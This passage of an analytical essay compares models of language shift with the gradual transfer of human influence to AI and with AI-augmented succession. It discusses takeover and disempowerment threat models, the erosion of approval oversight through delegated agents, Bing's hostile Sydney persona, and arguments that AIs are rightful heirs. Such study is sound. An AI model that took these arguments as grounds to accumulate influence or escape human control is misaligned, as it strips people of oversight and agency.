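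This version still lets people switch directly from one language to another. *Nationalism, Immigration and the Dynamics of Language Evolution* (da Silva Rocha, 2016) describes Minett and Wang's 2008 objection that some children would have to grow up speaking a language their parents didn't know. In Minett and Wang's model, adults can add a language but never lose one, and a family loses a language only when bilingual parents raise a child who speaks just one. This is much closer to what happened in Gapun. One language still always replaces the other, unless someone raises the weaker language's status and changes how people learn it when it becomes endangered.

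The models disagree about whether bilinguals help languages coexist. Vazquez and colleagues found that adding them made coexistence harder. Seoane and Mira (2017), in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, trace much of the disagreement to an assumption about whom people want to talk to. If people learn a language only to talk to its monolingual speakers, they have no reason to learn it once the last of those speakers dies. If they also learn it to talk to bilinguals, the language can keep attracting learners. A 2014 model by Heinsalu, Patriarca and Léonard made the second assumption and produced lasting bilingualism, provided that people became bilingual more readily than they stopped being bilingual. But da Silva Rocha found that bilingualism always died out in a similar model when the rates of switching depended explicitly on each language's status.

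*Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco, 2022) also models how bilinguals use their languages. In this model, children replace a fixed proportion of the population at each step. The child of a monolingual parent learns the parent's language, while the child of a bilingual may learn both or only one. Which language the child misses depends on each language's prestige and how much the people around the family use it. Monolingual adults can learn the other language. Louf and colleagues kept a at 1, a value at which the original equation allows coexistence only if the two languages have exactly equal status.

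In the model's first example, the languages had equal prestige, bilinguals used both equally, and 2 per cent of people died at each step. One language disappeared when the learning rate was 0.02, but at 0.05 both survived and about half the population became bilingual. In the next example, one language had more prestige, 0.57 against 0.43, and bilinguals slightly preferred the less prestigious one. That language lost all its monolingual speakers but survived in a small bilingual community. Coexistence in this model therefore depends on people learning the other language quickly enough compared with the turnover of generations, and on bilinguals using the weaker language enough to offset its lower prestige.

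The second condition was missing in Gapun, where young adults who could speak Taiap almost never did. Larger communities face a similar problem. *A behavioural model of minority language shift* (Uriarte and Sperlich, 2021) points out that schools in the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales keep producing new bilinguals, yet people use the minority language less and less.

Even bilinguals who want to use a language may not know enough of it. *Bilingualism beyond a transitional state and its societal stability* (Kariyapperuma and De Silva, 2023) assumes that two bilinguals can use each language only as far as the less competent of them knows it. If one knows 90 per cent of a language and the other 40 per cent, they can use only 40 per cent of it together. In the paper's model, people gain more from bilingualism as this shared competence grows, which can keep the lower-status language alive. On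 the same assumption, partial knowledge like that of Gapun's youngest speakers would probably do little to protect a language.

### Distance and preference

A language can also survive because its speakers live close together. Seoane and Mira describe simulations in which a language with a status of 0.45 competed with one with a status of 0.55. The lower-status language survived and eventually replaced the other when its speakers started in a compact group, but it died out when they were more spread out.

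Brown and Wrathmall (2023), in *Geographical modelling of language decline*, simulated the retreat of Cornish on a map of Cornwall. They assumed that people mostly talk to others nearby and tend to conform to them. If people had no bias towards English, a stable border formed between the languages and Cornish survived west of it. If the bias was strong enough, the border moved west until nobody spoke Cornish. The simulations reproduced several features of the real retreat, but they were scaled to begin in 1200 and end in 1800, so they did not predict the date of extinction.

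Restoring the original conditions may not bring the old pattern back. Louf and colleagues simulated Belgium, where a border separates mostly Dutch-speaking and mostly French-speaking areas, using census data on where people live and commute. They gradually made it easier to learn the other language until most people across the country were bilingual, then made it as hard as before. A border formed again, but it ran through the countryside instead of around Brussels. They also found that making a language easier to learn could cause an extinction. Bilingualism spread from the border and ended the separation that had protected both languages, but learning was not yet easy enough for them to survive together.

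People's own preferences may not save a language either. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2023), in *Modeling language ideologies for the dynamics of languages in contact*, distinguish the variety that people speak from the one they would like to speak. Their model has a prestigious standard variety and a local one, though it applies equally to two languages. Each has a strength, s₁ for the standard and s₂ for the local variety, which measures its pull on people who prefer it. Both strengths are above one half, and the standard's is the greater. If α is the share of people who prefer the standard, both varieties survive when α lies between

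(1 − s₁)(2s₂ − 1)/(s₁ + s₂ − 1) and s₁(2s₂ − 1)/(s₁ + s₂ − 1)

With s₁ at 0.8 and s₂ at 0.6, the range is from 10 to 40 per cent, so the local variety dies if half the population prefers the standard. In one of the paper's examples, s₂ is 0.55 and only 27 per cent of people prefer the standard, yet everyone ends up speaking it, including the nearly three-quarters who would rather speak the local variety. Raising s₂ to 0.6 is enough to save the local variety.

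This is the clearest demonstration in these models that a population can lose a language most of its members prefer, without anyone forcing them to give it up. People in the model switch partly because of what those around them speak, so a person who likes the local variety may still stop using it as chances to speak it become rarer. The model keeps preferences fixed, which Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues think is reasonable for about a generation. They also found that coexistence lasts exponentially longer in larger populations. In a village as small as Gapun, chance events could end a coexistence that would last almost indefinitely in a country.

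### How far the data support a threshold

Isern and Fort's results cast doubt on the threshold. When they fitted the original equation to the Quechua data separately, *a* was 1.98 and the threshold was about 75 per cent. The equation therefore predicts that Spanish speakers would have switched to Quechua wherever more than three-quarters of people spoke it, but historically they did not. For all of Wales, *a* was 0.92. At that value, the equation predicts that both languages survive, with Welsh settling at about 3 per cent of the population. Isern and Fort also find this implausible unless the groups live apart or policy protects the language.

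They proposed a simpler model in which people switch only from the low-status language to the high-status one. It has no threshold, because the weaker language declines however many speakers it has. It fitted the four data sets they tested at least as well as the original equation, with the same number of adjustable parameters. We therefore can't tell from those records whether a language has passed a tipping point or has been declining steadily since contact began.

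The data also fit poorly with the original model's assumption that no one is bilingual. The figures for minority speakers included everyone who could speak the language, and in the Scottish and Welsh cases, most of these people also spoke English.

A more recent analysis includes bilinguals but can't show whether thresholds exist. In *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined six cases in Europe and North America and concluded that bilinguals slowed the shift from the minority language to the majority one in five of them. However, they assumed that people switch at constant rates regardless of how many others speak each language, which rules out a tipping point. Some of the estimated rates are also hard to believe, such as English monolinguals in the United States becoming Spanish monolinguals faster than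 the reverse. They suggest that policy encouraged people to learn Spanish, but immigration from Spanish-speaking countries seems a more likely explanation.

The original 42 regions also can't show that decline is inevitable, or how often languages survive contact, because Abrams and Strogatz chose endangered languages. Their paper says the model can settle into stable bilingualism if a community raises a language's status when it starts to decline, as Quebec did for French through policy, education and advertising. Isern and Fort likewise credit Welsh-language policies since the 1970s with stabilising Welsh, whose decline would have continued to extinction in their one-way model.

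Newer models allow an even wider range of outcomes. In *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling*, Ammosov, Efendiev and Grenoble (2025) add people's ethnic identity and find that the numbers of speakers can settle or rise and fall in cycles, but they haven't fitted the model to a real community. Boissonneault and Vogt note in *A systematic and interdisciplinary review of mathematical models of language competition* that linguists have shown little interest in such models, possibly because linguists and modelers use different concepts and methods.

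Mathematically, sensible individual choices can create a threshold, and a community can cross it while most people still speak the language and hardly anyone is giving it up. It is much less certain whether any particular language has such a threshold, and its speakers would have great difficulty finding out. Yang and colleagues concede that researchers can estimate prestige only by fitting a model to what has already happened, so the market town could count its speakers every year and still not know what share it needed for the language to survive.

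## The gradual transfer of human influence to AI

The market town could lose its language while its people kept their votes, their wages and their say in local affairs. Gradual disempowerment threatens those things too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power and every system did what its users asked. They think the loss of influence could be permanent and might even end in human extinction.

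### Why economies, cultures and states need people

People influence society deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible influence, which may matter more. Economies, cultures and states can't run without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

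In the economy, people have money to spend mainly because someone needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and the share paid to workers has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex jobs, but AI may be able to do those jobs as well.

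The change could begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. If people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it and employers will spend less on teaching it. The profession then needs the machines sooner. Parents in the market town did something similar when they stopped speaking a language they expected to be of little use to their children.

The argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas, stories and practices need people to spread them. A useful recipe spreads because it helps those who know it. A harmful ideology can spread too, but one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, because an idea could then spread without human followers.

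Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes adopted an erratic and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get models from other companies to behave the same way. But people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so the case is only weak evidence that culture can spread without them.

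States depend on their citizens for taxes and to serve as officials, soldiers and police. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Rentier states come closest to escaping this dependence because they live on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxing their citizens' work. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to listen to everyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated its police would need its citizens even less.

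Depending less on people would not by itself give anyone a reason to harm them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore add that existing incentives already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment. AI systems that pursue those rewards more effectively would produce more of these harmful things, and people would have less power to object.

### Why one system might not correct another

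Kulveit and colleagues doubt that social systems will correct one another's problems, because the connections between them can also spread harm. Governments regulate markets, and voters and journalists put pressure on governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both public policy and public attitudes.

Fixing the problem in one area can also shift it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy coffee, but they now depend on the government for money instead of funding it through their taxes. This takes away one of their main means of pressure on the state and gives the state one over them. If the state also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains influence over what they believe. Giving voters more power over the state would help, but it would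 also make the state more vulnerable to whatever was manipulating the voters.

Humans could gradually lose influence to AI without anyone planning it, as people and institutions pursue ordinary interests. Companies that build AI already have reasons to oppose some regulation, governments compete with one another to develop AI, and some people in relationships with AI companions want to reduce the stigma.

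The tobacco case also supports the opposite conclusion. Many countries eventually taxed cigarettes heavily, banned advertising and persuaded large numbers of people to quit, although this correction came decades late. But governments needed the doctors, voters and officials who achieved it, so the case can't show whether correction would still work once governments no longer needed them.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

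Relative disempowerment leaves people well off but with less influence, while absolute disempowerment deprives them of basic necessities or freedoms. The first could turn into the second. Suppose total spending in an economy grows twentyfold, while the share that people control falls from 100% to 10%. People then have twice as much to spend as before but less influence over the economy. If AI companies' demand for land and energy then triples the price of food, housing and heating, people can afford only two-thirds as much of these necessities as they could at the start.

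Workers might get little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise in the early stages of automation, then collapse before it is complete. A worker who judged AI by her pay would have good reason to welcome it until quite late.

Politics could look similarly healthy. In the relative version, crime and corruption fall, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In the absolute version, people live under rules they can't understand without AI's help, and the state treats human involvement as a security risk or a source of delay.

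Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. In some ways these peoples' cultures are flourishing. Modern tools have let artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media have spread cultural knowledge, and connections between tribes have grown stronger. Yet they are marginal within the states that surround them. In a similar future, people might make more music, films and stories than ever while AI systems produced most of the culture around them and increasingly selected what they saw. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but they think it would leave people much less able to influence how culture develops.

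The comparison helps show how a culture could be lively and still have little influence. It is less useful as a model of how people would lose influence to AI, because conquest, the seizure of land and forced schooling did much to marginalise Indigenous peoples. Indigenous people can also vote, bring lawsuits and win allies among other citizens, while people who had lost their influence to AI might have no equivalent options.

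### Delegating to a personal agent

People can now buy an AI assistant that starts work before they ask. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent of this kind on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched its own, called Dots, three weeks later. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has a computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It keeps working when its user is away. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the agents as "built to handle everything". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan.

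Suppose the woman sets one up. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television she bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request once she approves, which she would be foolish not to do. Next it finds an unexpected increase in her internet bill and looks for a better deal. So far she has given up hardly any decisions, because she would never have checked the price of a television she already owned. Tok Pisin came to Gapun in much the same way, as an addition to the languages people already spoke.

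For now, she also decides whether sensitive actions go ahead, because Dots ask for approval first. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's new Wallet feature also need approval. But people get tired of approving things. On Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, users accepted about 97 per cent of permission requests in a sample week, and many turned the requests off. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes the company's response, an AI model that approves routine actions on the user's behalf. Most of the requests were probably harmless, users had complained about the interruptions, and they handed over the approvals as voluntarily as they had handed over the work.

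Delegation has wider effects when many people delegate the same thing. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's Muse, and a quarter of them used it daily, most commonly for shopping. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta is working with companies including Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents. Meta's chief financial officer expects the market to move away from agents that navigate websites as a person would. If that happens, shops would have less reason to maintain websites for people, and customers who like browsing would have fewer places to do it.

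These early figures for a new product count the people who have set up an agent. They give little indication of how many decisions those people have given up, and shopping is only a small part of anyone's agency. The influence would also go mainly to other people. As Osmonbekov points out, Meta would have more say over which sellers customers find and where they spend their money. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the centralisation of power among the five most severe AI risks for the next five years. People would lose this influence altogether only if Meta's executives also delegated their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to do so, because those that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind.

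### How people might keep their influence

People could stop working and still own the machines. A retired couple living on investments earns no wages but can still vote, and nobody thinks of them as powerless. If everyone owned part of the AI industry, dividends could replace wages, and shareholders could vote on what the companies did.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or a basic income might keep people well off. But owners who left every decision to AI would still be relatively disempowered. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. The retired couple are safe partly because the state needs working people, who expect to retire on the same terms. If nobody worked, habit and law alone might not be enough to make the state keep respecting those terms.

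The same uncertainty applies to votes. No constitution requires citizens to be useful in order to vote, and Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of large oil revenues. Its democracy was well established before those revenues began, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government becomes less dependent on taxpayers. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so it has experienced only part of the change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

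AI could also give people more influence. An AI advocate that worked for one person could read her contracts, contest a benefits decision and argue with a company's own agent, which would give many people help that only the rich can now afford. Advocates might even help people coordinate. The parents in the market town had no practical way to agree to all keep speaking the old language at home, but a million advocates could perhaps negotiate such an agreement for their users overnight.

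Such an advocate has to be loyal, and its user has to be able to tell that it is. Muse is free for most consumers, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when it helps them complete a sale. That gives Meta a reason to want the woman to buy something, even when she would do better to buy nothing. She could have a second AI check the first, but then she would need a reason to trust the second. Even a loyal advocate would work towards whatever aims she had, and the AI systems that chose her news and entertainment might have done much to shape those aims.

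Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise another objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by human and organisational change. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but new drugs would still have to go through years of clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained technologies that people used.

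Slow change would give people time to notice what they were losing and to reform their institutions, which Kapoor and colleagues consider essential. Companies and governments would also still need people, since a hospital that can't change faster than its staff evidently depends on them. While that lasted, people would keep the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing. But Kulveit and colleagues don't predict when the loss will happen. Language shift commonly takes three generations, and many languages have still died out. A company that finds that its staff slow it down also has a reason to look for ways to do without them. So this is a strong objection to predictions of a sudden loss, but a weaker one to the claim that influence will eventually pass to AI.

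### When powerful AI would disempower people

Even if AI systems become powerful, it takes a further argument to show that people become powerless. Bales says in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that this step has received comparatively little attention. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power and sets aside the gradual transfer of influence, but his distinctions are useful for both.

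A basketball coach has power over her players, since she decides how they train and where they play. If they have agreed to this and it helps them, it would be strange to say she disempowers them. Bales therefore distinguishes three ways people could lose out. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

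In these terms, relative disempowerment is largely disenfranchisement without incapacitation. People live well but have little effect on where their society is going. Absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Whether either involves domination is harder to settle, because it depends on whether the power is illegitimate. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he mentions one plausible test, which is whether its holders could use it against the interests of the people under it.

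The players can sack the coach, or at least leave the team. People who willingly handed their decisions to AI would be in much the same position if they could take those decisions back. If they couldn't, only their original agreement would be left to justify the arrangement. People can be disenfranchised even if they agreed to it, since a population that gladly gave up its influence would have as little of it as a conquered one.

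Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative. This objection is weaker against a gradual transfer of influence, because an AI system that people appoint doesn't have to overcome human resistance as one that takes power by force would. However, Kulveit and colleagues' argument still depends on AI that can replace people in almost every role, since people would keep some bargaining power if there were important work that only they could do.

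### Language shift and the transfer to AI compared

The two processes are most alike in how they begin.

| | Language shift | Transfer of influence to AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people give up | A language, one domain at a time | Decisions, one domain at a time |
| Why they do it | Schooling, jobs and status | Time, money and better results |
| Overlap | Bilinguals can use either language | People can decide with or without AI |
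| Break in transmission | Children don't learn the language | Young people don't learn to do the work |
| Who takes over | Speakers of another language | AI systems, or the companies that run them |

Language shift and the transfer of influence to AI differ more in what people have afterwards, and on this point the comparison is too reassuring. The young women of Oberwart who raised German-speaking children brought them into another human community, with schools, jobs, courts and elections that the children could use. People who hand decisions to AI don't join a community of AI systems or acquire its powers, unless they are augmented so much that they could count as successors.

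In Abrams and Strogatz's model of two competing languages, one language gains every speaker that the other loses, so both shares always consist of people. However far the town moves from one language to the other, German or Tok Pisin will continue to change in ways that suit its speakers. Influence over an economy, by contrast, can pass from people to AI. If people's share falls from 1 to 0.1, the other 0.9 may belong to systems that don't need people as workers, customers or taxpayers. Unlike a language, which would lose its speakers if it stopped suiting them, such an economy could continue without suiting people. This makes the transfer to AI more dangerous than language shift, provided that AI can operate without people. At present it can't, because people still build the data centres, supply the electricity and pay the subscriptions.

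A community past a tipping point needs outside help to reverse the change. When the loss is local, sources of that help remain. Oberwart has Hungary across the border, and even Gapun has Kulick's dictionary and linguists elsewhere who can read it. If people everywhere lost their influence to AI, there would be no unaffected country to send teachers or show that another arrangement worked, and there might be no unaffected human community at all.

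This difference matters only if the loss is global. Some countries might keep people in charge of their courts or armies, and could later help others do the same. Archives would also help more than they do with a language. Nobody ever wrote down most of what Taiap's fluent speakers knew, whereas governments and companies keep extensive records of how they work, which a later generation could consult if it wanted to run, say, a tax office again.

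The speeds also differ, though adoption figures exaggerate the gap. Ten million people set up Muse in six weeks, while language shift usually takes decades, but setting up an agent is more like learning a few words of a new language than forgetting the old one. If the transfer took ten or twenty years instead of three generations, governments would have less time to respond, and it would be harder to stop. But more people would remember the earlier arrangement and still be able to do the work, so the change would be easier to notice and, for a while, easier to undo. In Gapun, the change was so slow that no generation saw all of it, and each could regard its own part as normal.

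The most serious difference is that people need agency to recover anything else they lose. People who lose a language can still organise, raise money and pass laws to bring it back. Public policy could support French in Quebec and Welsh in Wales partly because their speakers had kept the vote. Losing influence takes away these means of recovery, so each stage of the loss makes the next one harder to resist.

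A partial loss would leave some of those means in place. Losing the skill to run an institution is also different from losing authority over it. If people had forgotten how to run their tax office but the AI systems running it still obeyed them, they could order the systems to train human staff and hand the office back. That would be slow and expensive, and voters might see little reason to do it while their refunds arrived on time. If the systems no longer obeyed such orders, or if the only officials who could give them did whatever the systems advised, the manuals would do little to help people take the office back.

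## Replacement by AI-augmented successors

Unlike a loss of influence, replacement would leave no humans of the present kind. But it could happen through similar choices, if patients, parents and children each accepted an improvement that seemed worthwhile.

### From assistants to artificial minds

Suppose the woman with the AI assistant goes deaf in old age and gets an implant that restores some of her hearing. Her daughter is healthy but chooses a brain implant that lets her consult an assistant without speaking, because most of her colleagues have one. The daughter edits her son's genes so that he learns quickly. As parts of his brain age, he replaces them with artificial ones, and by ninety he does most of his thinking in hardware. His own children start life as software, modelled partly on him. Other families do much the same, until the last people without augmentation die childless.

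| Step | What exists in 2026 | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | AI agents in everyday use | |
| Implants | Hearing implants, and trial devices that let some paralysed people control a computer | Implants that make a healthy person think better |
| Edited biology | Gene editing for some blood diseases, and at least two children born from edited embryos | Edits that reliably raise intelligence |
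| Mostly artificial minds | A wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain | Artificial replacements for brain tissue, and uploads |
| No unaugmented humans | | The whole step |

The widest gap is between current brain research and the first artificial minds. A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram of a human brain would not show how to run it as a mind, or whether anything running on it would have experiences. Some people in the industry talk as if the problem were nearly solved. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically.

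The final step depends less on technology than on how people come to see those who refuse augmentation. In an online discussion of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, one reader imagines a future majority who believe that unenhanced humans suffer needlessly, much as people today believe that every child should go to school. If that view took hold, parents who refused to augment a child might look negligent, and refusing would have far worse consequences for the last families to do so than for the first.

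### When change becomes replacement

The philosopher Derek Parfit studied a version of this problem for a single person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines surgeons replacing some or all of his cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo. If they replace very few, he wakes up almost unchanged, but if they replace them all, he is gone and a copy of Garbo wakes up. It is hard to believe that at some point between these cases, replacing a few more cells makes the difference between his living and dying. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases the question "Would that be me?" has no definite answer, even for someone who knows every fact about the operation. He thought this mattered less than people suppose, because what we have reason to care about is how much of a person's psychology continues.

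Parfit distinguished two ways in which a person's psychology can persist. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and comes in degrees. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain in which each stage has strong links to the next, so the first and last stages can have almost nothing in common. If each generation on the augmentation path kept a random 90 per cent of the values and traits it inherited, parents would easily recognise themselves in their children, but only about 35 per cent of the original would remain after ten generations and 7 per cent after twenty-five.

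The spectrum has no date on which the family stopped being human. The two ends still differ, and Parfit didn't think he would survive as Garbo. The test is also less decisive for a population than for a person, because ordinary reproduction already replaces everybody. Everyone who was alive in 1880 has died, and people don't regard this as the replacement of humanity. Something else must distinguish the replacement of humanity from ordinary generational change, such as what the successors inherit or how they replace the earlier people.

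In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery puts most weight on how the earlier people are replaced. She accepts a very gradual change in which each generation endorses the next and is not replaced at any particular moment, roughly as apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She rejects that outcome however admirable the llamas are. She also considers editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, a case close to Parfit's operation. She is unsure about this, but would perhaps accept it if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it.

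She would not let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder people, and she sees no reason to apologise for that preference or to give it up when the newcomers are AIs. Most people probably feel the same about their own families, and would think it odd to be asked for an impartial justification. Her view doesn't depend on a belief that only biological creatures matter, which she agrees would be hard to defend.

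One reader objected that evolution also gave him a desire to hurt his opponents, which he works hard to suppress. Inherited preferences do need scrutiny, but love of one's family is much easier to defend than a desire for revenge. A more serious problem for Panickssery is that each step on the path might change the people who have to endorse the next one. The grandson with the edited genes and the artificial brain tissue may approve of software children partly because of what his mother chose for him, and it is unclear whether that kind of approval could count as consent.

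### AIs as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson would consider the software children as much our descendants as the grandson. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that for at least ten thousand years humans have passed on most of what shapes their behaviour through culture rather than DNA. He says developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and curiosity, which those AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they help build. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means the word literally. In the general theory of natural selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist that have a similar tendency to produce more.

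He concludes that people are applying the wrong instinct to AI. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their offspring, even very different ones. He compares the fear of AI to a proposal to stop anyone from leaving Earth, in case people in space one day outnumber those at home. No one has settled in space yet, so anyone who makes the proposal is taking sides against their own descendants.

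Hanson also points out that human values would change without AI. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says we should accept about as much change in digital minds as biological humans would have undergone without them, even if it happens sooner. Someone who expects the humans of the year 3000 to be very strange, but would not fight them, needs a reason to treat equally strange AIs differently.

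The appeal to natural selection is much weaker. Selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, but that gives us no reason to do so. Bostrom (2004) observes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that if a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but the result would still be terrible. A commenter on Hanson's post makes the related point that many people care about having human descendants, and calling AIs "descendants" doesn't make people care about them in the same way.

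The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that there is something uncomfortable about trying to control the values of those who come after us, but replies that some differences do justify fear, such as a neighbour's willingness to commit murder. He also thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs will have roughly human values if developers train them to fit into a human economy. If future humans would have values that horrified us even after full reflection, that seems like a reason to worry about them too, rather than to stop worrying about AIs.

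Hanson's criteria allow some resistance. The descendants he considers most worth indulging include those who "least hurt other descendants", so an AI lineage that crowded out biological children would do badly by this measure. Harm could therefore justify fighting AIs, though strangeness alone would not. In 2023 Hanson was reassured partly by his belief that AIs were at least decades from being able to replace humans in most job tasks, but that forecast now looks much less plausible.

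### What a successor should carry forward

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, assumes that intelligence will go beyond humanity and asks what would make a "worthy successor". He looks for consciousness and a capacity to keep developing new powers and forms of value. In a 2026 conversation for Nonzero, he and the writer Robert Wright discussed succession scenarios to avoid.

There are good reasons to ask his question early. Few people expect *Homo sapiens* to last forever in its present form, and people who refuse to discuss what should come next leave the decision to whoever builds the successors. Parents in Gapun never asked which parts of their inheritance they most wanted their grandchildren to have, and the children were speaking Tok Pisin before anyone might have asked. *The standard case for delaying AI* adds that AIs that outlived humanity could still build a large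 civilisation, so human extinction would not necessarily end all moral value, whereas the complete destruction of civilisation would.

Faggella's guests give different answers. In The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, the cosmologist says humans should step aside if the AIs are conscious. In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, the proposed successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI and needn't exclude anyone. In *Matthew Barnett’s Shortform*, Barnett expects even AIs with goals unlike ours to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts. He would give them some control of the future, as he would give some to human children who don't share his exact values.

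But even a worthy successor would not give humans a reason to die out. Parents can be delighted with their children and carry on living, and under Barnett's proposal humans would only share control. Justifying replacement requires a further claim, either that there isn't room for both or that human lives would waste resources that better minds could use. The claim about waste would equally justify replacing less gifted people with more gifted ones, which almost nobody accepts.

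Giving up control is also different from giving up human experience. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and hopes it will be kind. He called this "still much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. Under this arrangement, people would have no say but would go on falling in love and burying their parents. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) describes many technologists who reject AI successors but still want posthumans to take over from the biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of existing people. They might keep control but end human life as anyone has known it. An argument for one of these changes gives little support to the other. If an AI could run a health service better than any minister,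 that would be a reason to let it do so, but not a reason for people to stop having children.

### Why the idea of succession spreads

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that the spread of these views has little to do with how good the arguments are. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he writes that most people who build AI know the argument that much more powerful minds might escape human control, but work on such minds anyway. They also want to think of themselves as good people. Believing that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs resolves this tension by making a dangerous project seem heroic. People can assemble this belief from ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, the moral success of campaigns against racism, and the feeling that progress is inevitable.

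Elon Musk's public remarks could illustrate this. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts a quarrel at his birthday party in 2015, when the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human. In October 2026, when he had his own AI company, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer.) Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people read the post as approval of replacing humans. The post fits Kulveit's account, but it was one line on social media and Musk may have been joking.

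Readers of Kulveit's essay objected that a similar story could discredit almost any belief. For example, people might worry about AI catastrophe because they enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret. Kulveit replied in the discussion of his essay that questions about ultimate value are so difficult that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position, so people tend to pick the reasons that suit what they already believe. That may well be true, but it applies to both sides. His account is a good reason for AI developers to distrust their own enthusiasm for succession, but it can't show that Hanson or Faggella is wrong. Kulveit gives his counter-arguments separately, in an appendix. One is that humanity could become much wiser than it is now, and should do that before it considers handing anything over.

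### What competition might select for

People might agree on exactly what a successor should inherit and still not get it, if competition determined which successors survived. Bostrom imagines a population of uploads who begin to hire out parts of their own thinking. Instead of knowing arithmetic, an upload can buy time on a specialist module, and soon it can do the same for choosing words and running its personal life. Those who prefer to keep all their faculties are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. Eventually the economy might consist of modules working for other modules, with enormous wealth and no conscious being to enjoy it. In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, because love, jokes and music no longer help anyone to compete.

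For the first scenario to happen, minds would have to be divisible into modules that work well with modules from other minds. A mathematical module may function properly only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case whole minds of roughly human size would remain competitive. The most efficient arrangements would also have to lack consciousness, and nobody knows whether they would. If every system able to do such work is conscious, only the second scenario remains possible.

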